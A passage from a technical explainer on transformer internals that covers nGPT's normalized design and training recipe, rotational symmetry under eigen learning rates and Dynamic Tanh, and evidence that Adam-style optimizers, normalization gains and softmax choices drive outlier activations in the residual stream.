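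Much of the original gap may therefore come from QK normalization, which nGPT has and the 2024 baseline apparently lacked. Franke and colleagues found that adding QK normalization to the baseline lowered its loss by 2.6% in a test with the settings of the public nGPT code. Loshchilov and colleagues had rejected this explanation because removing QK normalization from nGPT raised its loss by only 0.12%. But QK normalization could help a standard transformer much more than it helps nGPT, where the stream and the weight vectors already have length one.

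In that test, Franke and colleagues' versions of nGPT and of the baseline without QK normalization matched the published losses, so an error in their version of nGPT is unlikely to explain the smaller speedup. They suggest several other causes, which they did not test separately. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the longest 2024 training runs repeated the same text up to 50 times, while Franke and colleagues did not finish one pass through SlimPajama. They also trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens, and the 2024 speedup was largest for long sequences.

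The extra time per step shrank too. With compiled code and a baseline that also had QK normalization, nGPT took 9.6% longer per step.

Franke and colleagues included DyT in one comparison, which trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. nGPT did slightly better than the standard transformer and DyT did much worse, even though Franke and colleagues tuned DyT's learning rate and started its α at 1.0, the best value Zhu and colleagues found for this width. The run was short, and DyT's disadvantage in language models has been largest in short runs.

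nGPT also had a small advantage in longer training with a standard optimizer. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) used AdamW to train a standard transformer and an nGPT, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was 1.47 for the standard model and 1.46 for nGPT, which also did somewhat better on six standard tests.

### The 2026 recipe

Loshchilov and Ginsburg returned to the design in *Training nGPT* (August 2026), this time with larger hybrid models that combine attention with Mamba-2 blocks. These blocks carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The models also used a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs. The largest had 30 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active for each token.

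At six sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters, nGPT's validation loss was 2.6% to 3.4% lower than that of a baseline transformer. The baseline has normalization layers, which nGPT removes, although Loshchilov and Ginsburg call the baseline "unnormalized". At 30 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, nGPT's loss was 1.175 and the baseline's was 1.211. The nGPT model reached the baseline's loss with about half as many tokens, and its training had an overhead of about 6%.

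This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the training method for nGPT only. The baseline used AdamW, a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and a sharp decrease at the end. The nGPT models used several new components, including:

- GatedAdamW, a variant of AdamW that makes larger updates to weights whose gradients are extremely small.
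- A learning rate that falls quickly at first and then slowly.
- A correction to the gradients at the output. In an 8-billion-parameter nGPT model, the average of s_z had kept growing during training, which increased the gradients for the whole network. The correction removes this growth.

The recipe also caps how far most weight vectors can turn in one step. It includes three smaller changes to the optimizer, each of which barely affected the loss when tested separately.

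Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested one part of the new optimizer, the gate, separately. Within nGPT, the new gate saved 15% to 20% of the tokens compared with the ordinary one, much less than the total saving. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from normalization and the rest of the recipe together. They had a limited computing budget and left a full set of ablations for later, so they did not test an unnormalized model trained with as much of the new recipe as it can use.

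The results with AdamW suggest that the recipe matters a lot. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% lower loss is equivalent to 20% to 25% faster training. By that estimate, the gap of about 0.7% at 1.2 billion parameters corresponds to training about 1.15 times as fast, and a gap of 3% corresponds to training 1.7 to 2 times as fast. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* also trained a 30-billion-parameter hybrid with AdamW and found similar losses for both designs. But that run had covered only about half of its planned 1 trillion tokens, and nGPT's relative performance tends to improve late in training. The recipe may also need normalization to work, in which case it makes little sense to separate their effects.

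### What a rotation leaves unchanged

To test the symmetry, we rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q and adjust the weights and embeddings as before. In nGPT, the adjusted weights must also satisfy the length rule, and they do. Every vector that nGPT normalizes has one entry per residual coordinate, so Q rotates it without changing its length.

Norm commutes with Q for the same reason that RMSNorm without its gain does, and Norm has no gain to move into the next matrix. The factors s_qk, s_u, s_ν and s_z don't break the symmetry either, because they act on queries, keys, neurons and token scores, after a reading matrix has cancelled the rotation. Apart from the eigen learning rates, nGPT is therefore symmetric under every rotation of the stream.

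The length rule preserves the symmetry because of the direction in which nGPT applies it. Franke and colleagues' anGPT instead limits the length of the set of weights that feeds each output of a matrix. For a matrix that writes to the stream, this means one limit per residual coordinate, which a rotation can break. For example, if two coordinates both have the weights (1, 0), rotating by 45 degrees turns these into (0, 0) and (1.41, 0), and the second exceeds the limit of 1. anGPT can still compute the same function because it normalizes the block's output afterwards, so dividing the whole matrix by 1.41 brings the weights within the limit without changing the result.

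### Unequal rates fix the axes

The eigen learning rates do not survive a general rotation. Let A be the diagonal matrix with the rates α on its diagonal. Before the outer Norm, the original network computes

h + A(h_A − h)

After the rotation, the stream holds Qh and the block returns Qh_A, so the network computes

Qh + AQ(h_A − h)

To behave as before, it would have to produce the rotated version of the old result:

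Qh + QA(h_A − h)

The two agree for every h and h_A only if AQ = QA. In terms of single entries, this means

(αᵢ − αⱼ) Qᵢⱼ = 0

So if coordinates i and j have different rates, Qᵢⱼ must be zero, and the rotation can't mix them. The outer Norm doesn't lift this restriction, because it removes only differences in length, and the differences here are in direction.

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates with rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and let h = (1, 0) and h_A = (0, 1). The update moves h to (0.9, 0.5), a turn of 29 degrees. If we first rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, h becomes (0.71, 0.71) and h_A becomes (−0.71, 0.71). These differ only in the coordinate with the low rate, so the same update turns h by 6 degrees. If both coordinates had a rate of 0.3, the update would turn h by 23 degrees with or without the rotation.

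Learning different rates could make up for the rotation only if the new rates formed a diagonal matrix equal to QAQᵀ. When the original rates all differ, QAQᵀ is diagonal only if Q is a signed permutation. Any other rotation produces non-zero entries off the diagonal, which nGPT has no parameters to represent. With d = 1,024, the full matrix has more than a million entries, while nGPT has 1,024 rates.

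An nGPT network whose rates all differ therefore has the same symmetries as a DyT network. Rotations can still mix two coordinates if their rates are equal in every rate vector, since the whole stream must rotate in the same way. Each layer has two rate vectors, so a 24-layer model would need 48 exact matches, which are very unlikely once training has adjusted each rate separately.

### Why no matrix can absorb the rates

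The gain of an RMSNorm layer also has one number per coordinate, but it doesn't break the symmetry of a pre-norm transformer because it acts on the branch, just before a matrix that can absorb it. An eigen learning rate also acts on the skip path, where the stream keeps only the fraction 1 − αᵢ of coordinate i and no matrix follows to absorb the scaling. Adding a d × d matrix to every skip connection, much as SliceGPT does, would provide one, but the result would no longer be nGPT.

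Loshchilov and colleagues normally force the rates to be positive, but training gave practically the same results when they allowed negative ones. They argue that a negative rate is equivalent to a positive one if W_out also flips the sign of that coordinate. This is true of the block's contribution but not of the skip path, where a rate of 0.2 keeps 0.8 of the old value and a rate of −0.2 keeps 1.2 of it. No change to W_out can undo that difference. The results may have matched because the rates stayed positive even without the constraint, since they start at 0.05 and end well above it on average.

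In DyT, the tanh breaks rotational symmetry for any non-zero α, even before training, and the size of the effect depends on how large the stream's values are. An untrained nGPT network has complete rotational symmetry, since all its rates start at 0.05. Training breaks the symmetry by making the rates unequal, and the size of the effect depends on how unequal they become. nGPT's architecture still privileges the coordinate axes, because it lets the network vary its step size along them and along no other set of directions. If nGPT learned the full matrix B instead of its diagonal, the rotated network would also be a valid nGPT network, and the architecture would no longer privilege the axes.

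### Slow and fast coordinates

Different rates could lead the network to use coordinates for different purposes. Suppose one coordinate has a rate of 0.1 in every block and another has a rate of 0.3. After ten updates, the slow coordinate retains 0.9¹⁰ (about 35%) of its starting value and the fast one 0.7¹⁰ (about 3%), ignoring the outer Norm, which multiplies both by the same factor. The slow coordinate therefore keeps a share about 12 times as large.

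Slow coordinates would suit information needed in many layers, such as the identity of the current token, and fast coordinates would suit the results of recent blocks. A standard pre-norm transformer has no such distinction, because its skip path carries every coordinate forward in full. This division of information in nGPT is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have looked for it in a trained model. The network could also avoid the division, since a block can preserve old information even in a fast coordinate by copying it into its output.

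It is hard to tell from the published results how unequal the rates become across coordinates. Loshchilov and colleagues report the average rate for each layer and show histograms that combine the rates of all layers, but they give no figure for the spread across coordinates. Differences between layers would make such a histogram wide even if all coordinates within each layer had the same rate.

When an nGPT ablation replaced each rate vector with a single learned number, the attention rates averaged 0.30 instead of 0.22, and the MLP rates 0.36 instead of 0.33. If the same rate had suited every coordinate, the two versions should have settled on similar values. The difference indirectly suggests that the best rate varies somewhat across coordinates, although one learned number may also train differently from a thousand.

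### What happens with a single rate

In the same ablation, Loshchilov and colleagues compared per-coordinate rates with a single rate per block, using nGPT models with 0.5 billion parameters trained on about 52 billion tokens. The single rate raised the validation loss by 0.22%, from 2.252 to about 2.257, but it also raised the average accuracy on five tasks from 54.4% to 54.9%.

With a single rate, A is a multiple of the identity matrix and commutes with every Q, so the network has complete rotational symmetry even if it keeps all the other scaling factors. At this scale, using a single rate would therefore remove nGPT's privileged axes with almost no increase in loss. The difference in loss may not be real, because Loshchilov and colleagues report only one result per version. Changing only the starting value of s_qk had a larger effect, lowering the loss by 0.33%.

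*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses a related update without a learned step size. It adds the block's output to the stream and projects the sum back onto the sphere, which also treats every direction alike. The study concerns grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data, so it doesn't show how well the simpler update would work in a large language model.

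Loshchilov and Ginsburg kept the rate vectors in their 2026 models and did not repeat the ablation. For the new Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts blocks, however, they scaled the block's input by a single number instead of a vector. They saw no significant difference between the two options and noted that a single number scales all directions equally.

Even with a single rate, the stream's coordinates could come to look unusual during training, because the optimizer may still favour the stored axes.

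### Does length one prevent outliers?

Keeping the stream at length one limits every coordinate to values between −1 and 1, but it doesn't rule out outliers. A coordinate is an outlier because of its size relative to the others, which doesn't change when the whole vector is rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change kurtosis either, so a vector of length one can still have a kurtosis of about d.

The modest step sizes don't prevent outliers either. Suppose the stream has 1,024 coordinates that follow a bell curve, all rates are 0.3, and a block returns a vector entirely along one axis. After one update, that coordinate is about 0.39, while the others are typically about 0.03 in size. The stream's kurtosis rises from 3 to about 27.

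An outlier would force the other coordinates to be smaller, though. If one coordinate is 0.9, the squares of the others must add up to 0.19, so together they have a length of only 0.44. Every cosine that depends on those other coordinates shrinks accordingly. RMSNorm imposes the same trade-off on each block's input, but its gain can then reduce the outlier and amplify the rest. nGPT has no such gain on the stream, which may discourage outliers.

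Measuring the kurtosis of the residual stream or counting the outlier dimensions in an nGPT model would settle this, but no published work appears to report either. The closest evidence comes from quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), which outliers make harder. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small group of numbers a shared scale. If one number in the group is very large, the scale must increase to fit it, and the small numbers lose most of their precision.

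Standard transformers usually need extra techniques to train in this format. A common one is the random Hadamard transform, a rotation that spreads each outlier over many coordinates before rounding. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* trained nGPT models without this transform. At 1.2 billion parameters, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit training raised nGPT's loss from 1.46 to 1.50. A standard transformer's loss rose from 1.47 to 1.52 even with the transform.

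The paper's analysis suggests that nGPT's advantage in handling rounding errors arises when the products in each dot product are summed, rather than from having fewer outliers. It compares an nGPT model and a standard transformer, each with 3.6 billion parameters, by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the correct values divided by the squared size of the rounding errors. For single weights and activations, the ratio was about 19 decibels in both models. They differed only after the network had summed the 4,096 products in each dot product, when the ratio was 26 decibels in nGPT and 18.6 in the standard model, a difference of more than a factor of five.

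The products summed in an nGPT dot product have an average correlation of 0.0013, about 14 times that of the standard model. Correlated terms reinforce each other in the sum, while the rounding errors are nearly independent and partly cancel. Over 4,096 terms, these correlations would alone give nGPT an advantage of 6.7 decibels, close to the one measured.

The paper's explanation is that a few very large coordinates can dominate a dot product in a standard transformer, whereas nGPT has to spread the signal over many. If so, nGPT relies less on outliers, but the paper infers this from the sums and doesn't measure how much single coordinates contribute. It also leaves the source of the correlation for future work.

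The equal signal-to-noise ratios for single activations also don't show that the two designs have equally many outliers, because two streams with very different kurtosis could have the same ratio. If a group contains one very large number, the format can store that number accurately while rounding its small neighbours to zero. The ratio can stay high because the large number makes up most of the group's squared size.

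## Why do some coordinates stand out even in transformers whose architecture has no preferred basis?

A transformer with complete rotational symmetry can still finish training with a few coordinates far larger than the rest. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard optimizer, which adjusts each weight at its own rate and therefore depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. DyT and nGPT models usually train with Adam or a close variant too, so any effect of the tanh or the eigen learning rates comes on top of Adam's.

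### Outliers without preferred axes

Tim Dettmers reported that some residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. This puzzled Elhage and colleagues, who expected large features to be spread over many coordinates. They used a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates to look for what concentrates the large values in particular coordinates.

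In a test batch of 128 texts with 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. These were 2% to 5% of the stream's coordinates, and their number grew with depth. The average kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations reduced it almost exactly to 3, so the extreme values came from how the vectors lay relative to the stored axes.

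LayerNorm was the first suspected cause, because of its gain and mean subtraction. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a second model with the symmetric, single-scale RMSNorm described earlier. It performed as well as the LayerNorm model, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

The second possible explanation was rounding error. When a computer adds a small number to a large one, it loses some of the small number's digits, so a network might gain precision by giving its largest features their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the stream of the trained symmetric model and adjusted the weights to match, which can change the loss only through rounding. On average, the loss rose very slightly from about 3.02, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The trained network therefore works about as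 well when its large values don't lie along the axes.

*QuaRot* uses this in much larger models. Rotating LLAMA2-70B removes the outliers from its residual stream. Converting the rotated model to 4-bit numbers then raises its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) by at most 0.47.

### Rotations during training

Rotating a finished model doesn't test whether rounding errors in the gradients create outliers during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models rotate the stream's vector before each block reads it and rotate each block's output before adding it to the stream. Each rotation is next to a full matrix that could absorb it, so the rotations don't limit what the network can compute.

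In the "shared" model, every read uses the same rotation R and every write uses its inverse, so if the stored stream is h, all the blocks work with Rh. In the "independent" model, each read and each write has its own rotation, so no two blocks work in the same basis. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline.

| Model | Kurtosis of the stored stream | Kurtosis of what the MLP blocks receive |
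|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The shared model uses different axes for adding up the stream and for storing the weights. The outliers appeared on the axes of the weights. If rounding in the additions had caused them, they should have appeared in the stored stream instead.

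The independent model shows that one block can't produce a large outlier alone. If a block writes a large value along one axis of its own basis, the next rotation spreads that value over all the axes of the next block's basis. Large outliers seem to need many blocks that write along the same axis.

These experiments rule out several causes but don't test Adam directly, because Elhage and colleagues used it to train every model. They suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the basis, but they acknowledged that another mechanism might be responsible.

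### How Adam depends on the stored basis

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and updates the weight w by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The division cancels the scale of the gradient. A weight whose gradient is always 0.01 therefore moves as fast as one whose gradient is always 1.

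Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (1, 0.1). On the first step, after Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, √v equals the size of m, so both weights move by η and the step is (−η, −η). If the same model is stored in a basis rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves both stored numbers by η. In the original basis, that step is (−1.41η, 0), which has the same length as the first but points 45 degrees away from it. SGD takes the same step in both cases, which is (−η, −0.1η) in the original basis.

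Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this for SGD in general. If R rotates the list of all weights and L is the loss, the rotated problem has the loss L(Rᵀw), whose gradient at Rw is R∇L(w). One step of SGD then gives

Rw − ηR∇L(w) = R(w − η∇L(w))

which is the rotated version of the original step. The same holds at every later step, and momentum doesn't change it, because momentum only adds up past gradients. Adam fails the test because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of a rotated vector doesn't give the rotated squares.

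In a symmetric transformer, SGD should not favor any axis of the residual stream. Rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match also rotates the list of weights. Training usually starts from independent Gaussian weights, so any rotated starting point is as likely as the original. Rotating the starting weights this way makes SGD produce the same final network, rotated, so every orientation of the final network is equally likely. The stream may still have a dominant direction, but it would almost never lie along an axis, and the kurtosis should stay near 3.

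### The theory of 2026

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers have this property. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix with one column per coordinate of the space that we rotate. An update rule that uses only the current gradient respects every rotation if and only if it has the form

update = H(GGᵀ) · G

where the matrix H depends on nothing but GGᵀ. One direction is easy to check: a rotation turns G into GQ, but GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the update becomes the old one times Q. SGD has this form, with H a constant. No rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of G has it, much as no nonlinear elementwise function on the stream commutes with every rotation.

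Singh points out that Adam's updates commute with signed permutations, because Adam squares each gradient entry separately and squaring removes the sign. Signed permutations are also the only orthogonal matrices that commute with DyT's tanh, so Adam and the tanh single out the same axes.

Singh also tested the theory on attention. A head uses its query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating both matrices in the same way doesn't change what the head computes. He trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair started out differing only by such a rotation and saw the same data in the same order. As a control, he trained pairs that differed by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷.

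After one step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's W_QᵀW_K products differed by 56%. With SGD, or with a version of Adam that divides every weight's update by the same number, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the control pair. These rotations act inside the attention heads, and Singh didn't measure outliers in the residual stream. His results show that Adam can reach different networks from equivalent starting points, which is necessary but not sufficient for Adam to cause the outliers.

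Switching from SGD to Adam both breaks the symmetry and makes step sizes uneven. To separate these effects, he also compared nine optimizers on reconstructing a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The average error was 0.57 with Adam and 0.20 with the single shared divisor. Sharing the divisor only along each row, which restores the symmetry but keeps different step sizes for different rows, gave 0.46. The broken symmetry thus accounted for about 30% of the difference between Adam and the single shared divisor, and uneven step sizes for the rest.

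Adam's dependence on the basis also has a benefit. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in a randomly rotated version of the whole weight space, which mixes weights from different layers. Training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small ViT. Rotating only among the weights that feed the same neuron did no harm. Adam evidently benefits from the stored basis in some respects, even though Elhage and colleagues found that the model doesn't need its stream aligned with the axes.

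### Training with SGD

If Adam causes the outliers, a model trained with SGD shouldn't have them. This holds even for a transformer with only 12 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Adam raises the model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while SGD with momentum leaves it near 0 but needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

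In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. They also proposed OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in that basis, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still gives each direction its own step size, but these directions no longer match the axes along which the weights are stored.

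All the models in the next table use RMSNorm with a single scale and a modified attention function called softmax-1. Ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something, often the first token, even when no token is useful to it. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, which lets all the weights be close to 0.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
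| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

RMSProp also produces outliers. It divides by the running average of squared gradients, as Adam does, but has no momentum, so the division alone is enough to produce them. SGD with momentum trained for much longer than Adam and reached a lower perplexity, so its low kurtosis is not just a sign of a poorly trained network.

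OrthoAdam is the cleaner comparison because it trains for as long as Adam and changes little apart from the basis. Kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, while perplexity rose by only 0.2. In a larger test on a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 79 billion tokens, combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 lowered the kurtosis of all tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0. Perplexity was almost the same as with Adam and ordinary softmax.

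### When OrthoAdam is not enough

Kaul and colleagues also tested OrthoAdam and softmax-1 separately, in a GPT-2 and a Llama with 130 million parameters each. They trained these models on about eight times as many tokens as the models in the previous table, and again used the single-scale RMSNorm.

| Model | Attention | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
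| GPT-2 | softmax | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | softmax | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama | softmax | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama | softmax-1 | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama | softmax | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama | softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers from ordinary tokens but few from the first token. In Llama, it had no effect without softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier activations are unrelated problems. The GPT-2 results partly support this, but the Llama results don't, because neither change works there without the other.

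The softmax acts on attention scores, after the query and key matrices have cancelled any rotation of the stream. It could make the first token's vector very long, but it can't single out a coordinate axis. By the symmetry argument, all four OrthoAdam rows should be close to 3, because random matrices should remove any dependence on the stored axes. The two rows with ordinary softmax are far above 3, which the argument doesn't explain.

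The normalization layer's gain also mattered. In the shorter runs, with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, giving RMSNorm its usual per-coordinate gain raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 380.9. With LayerNorm, it was 188.4. The gain made less difference under Adam, where kurtosis was 140.0 with a single scale and 230.4 with one gain per coordinate. So a per-coordinate gain seems able to produce outliers even when the optimizer doesn't favour the stored axes.

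### Pretraining with Muon

Muon's updates also rotate with the residual stream, and Muon trains large models much faster than SGD does. It averages past gradients into a matrix G and factors it as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values (the strengths of G along different directions). It then uses UVᵀ as the update. If we rotate the stream by Q, then for a matrix that writes to the stream, G becomes QG = (QU)ΣVᵀ, and the update becomes QUVᵀ, the old update rotated.

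Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with an RMSNorm that has a single scale and added two full matrices, one after the embeddings and one before the unembedding. They still trained the embeddings with Adam, because using Muon there would slow training. The added matrices start out orthogonal and separate the embeddings' basis from the stream's, somewhat as the independent rotations of Elhage and colleagues separated the bases of the blocks.

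The next table compares models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens.

| Version | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Changing the optimizer for the other weight matrices reduced the excess kurtosis by only 13%. Combining Muon with only one of the two other changes gave an excess kurtosis of 67 or 703, depending on the change, and a version that also trained the embeddings with Muon had 361. Park and colleagues didn't test Adam with both other changes, so their results don't show how much of the drop to 0.04 depends on Muon.

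The pattern fits the symmetry argument, which predicts that the coordinate axes will be like any other directions only if nothing in the network or its training depends on the stored basis. The version with Muon alone still had per-coordinate gains and embeddings trained with Adam, and either could make the residual stream depend on that basis.

A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe remained free of outliers over 1 trillion tokens. Its heads still concentrated their attention on particular tokens, as they do in ordinary models. This suggests that such attention doesn't have to produce outliers, and that the softmax is not a general cause of them. Kaul and colleagues may have needed softmax-1 because of something specific to OrthoAdam.

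Introducing Muon late in training seems to have little effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam during distillation and fine-tuning and found only small differences in the activations. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of the benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other.

### Normalization matters even when it is symmetric

Factors other than Adam also influence the size of the outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) varied the normalization while keeping AdamW, a variant of Adam. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, they took the root mean square of each coordinate over all tokens before computing kurtosis. This kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d, the number of coordinates, when a single one dominates.

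In models with 130 million parameters, outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned parameters. The parameter-free RMSNorm is fully symmetric, yet it had the highest kurtosis. Outliers also appeared in both pre-norm and post-norm models.

He and colleagues then removed the normalization layers around the blocks. To keep training stable, they scaled down each branch and controlled the attention scores, mainly by normalizing queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model matched the perplexity of a LayerNorm model (13.9), and its kurtosis was much lower, peaking at around 20. Both models were trained with AdamW.

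A symmetric normalization layer can't select an axis, so Adam could determine where the outliers lie while normalization affects how large they become. He and colleagues changed several parts of the block at once, so their experiment doesn't prove that normalization is responsible.

They also found that smaller adaptive learning rates reduce outliers, as does SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a basis computed from the gradients. They trained a model with 125 million parameters using SOAP and the block without normalization. Converting this model to 8-bit numbers raised its perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87. The same conversion raised the perplexity of the standard pre-norm model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4.

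### From a preferred basis to a few huge coordinates

Adam's dependence on the basis explains how outliers can lie along the axes, but not why only a few coordinates become so large. The same dependence could also make all coordinates moderately uneven. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models belong to the outlier coordinates, for instance the weights a block uses to write to them. Adam must therefore have moved those weights further than the others, but it remains unclear why this happens at these particular coordinates.

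*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) offers a partial explanation for the first token's large vector. As the vector grows, the gradient driving its growth weakens, which would slow SGD. Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, so its steps stay about the same size and the vector's length grows linearly with training time. A simulation with a single trainable number reproduced this linear growth. In a three-layer transformer trained on a synthetic task, switching from Adam to SGD removed the peak in the first token's vector length.

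This explains the vector's length but not its direction. The same growth could occur along a diagonal, where no coordinate would stand out. A full explanation would also have to account for the effect of removing normalization and the outliers that remain with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax.

### Why Adam hides the effect of the tanh

If a DyT model trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 200, the cause might be the tanh, but it might also be Adam, since a symmetric GPT-2 trained with Adam reached 140 without a tanh. The direction of the outliers wouldn't identify the cause either, because Adam and the tanh favour the same axes.

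A comparison with an otherwise identical RMSNorm model doesn't isolate the tanh's effect either. DyT removes the normalization, which may lower kurtosis, as it did in He and colleagues' models. DyT also keeps a gain and a bias for each coordinate, and such gains raised kurtosis sharply in the OrthoAdam experiments. If the DyT model had fewer outliers than the RMSNorm model, the tanh might have spread the features over more coordinates, or the missing normalization might have weakened Adam's effect. Training only with Adam can't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict fewer outliers.

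nGPT has a similar problem, since its eigen learning rates also act along the stored axes. For both designs, a model trained with an optimizer that respects rotations would be more informative. A symmetric RMSNorm model trained in this way should have a kurtosis near 3, so a clear excess in the matching DyT model would point to the tanh, provided that DyT also had a single gain and no per-coordinate bias. Abouzeid has already trained DyT models with Muon, so the choice of optimizer is no obstacle.

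## What happens to outlier activations when Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization?

Three teams have trained language models with Dynamic Tanh and measured the largest values in the residual stream. The peak was roughly 25 to 80 times lower than in a comparable model with RMSNorm. In the two studies that looked at attention, many heads still concentrated on the first token. The teams disagree about how much Dynamic Tanh reduces accuracy and whether training needs outliers. They measured little besides the peak, and the peak is weak evidence about whether coordinates are statistically special.

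### Three measurements of the peak

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter LLaMA models with 2,048 residual coordinates on 100 billion tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models with 4,096 coordinates, also on 100 billion tokens. Their list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong. Two of the four team members, Zhu and LeCun, also worked on the original DyT paper. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models with 2,048 coordinates on 120 billion tokens. All three teams used Adam or AdamW.

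| Study | Peak, RMSNorm | Peak, DyT | Performance, RMSNorm | Performance, DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and colleagues, 1B | 1,416 | 47 | 50.3% accuracy | 49.9% accuracy |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 7B | 3,818 | 153 | perplexity 10.1 | perplexity 10.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2B | 6,000 | 73 | loss 1.964 | loss 2.216 |

Owen and colleagues used the criterion from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. In the 1B model with RMSNorm, the largest activation was about 1,800 times the median. With DyT it was 26 times the median, so the massive activations had disappeared.

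The other two teams give no median, which makes their peaks harder to interpret. We can multiply the embeddings and every W_out by 10 without changing an RMSNorm model's predictions, because the normalization divides the factor out. The same is true of a DyT model if we also divide every α by 10. A raw peak therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale, which cancels in the ratio of the peak to the median. In the 1B models, the peak fell by a factor of 30 with DyT, but the ratio fell by a factor of 68 because the median rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

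The peak also depends on ordinary training settings. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and other settings of their RMSNorm model, and its peak ranged from 1,447 to 12,275. The DyT model's peak of 153 is far below that range, so the choice of settings is unlikely to explain it.

The comparison by Qiu and colleagues is harder to interpret because the two models used different learning rates. The DyT model diverged at 0.001 and trained only at 0.0005, while the RMSNorm model used 0.0043. A lower learning rate can reduce outliers by itself. In the 7B RMSNorm model, cutting the rate to a quarter lowered the peak from 3,818 to 1,447. Some of the drop from 6,000 to 73 may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the tanh.

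### How one coordinate can turn down the others

Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers help a network control the size of its other activations. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest near 1. Its root mean square is about 15.7, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.06. If the large coordinate fell to 1, RMSNorm would leave them near 1. A block that writes to this coordinate can therefore change the strength of the other 4,095 in every later block's input.

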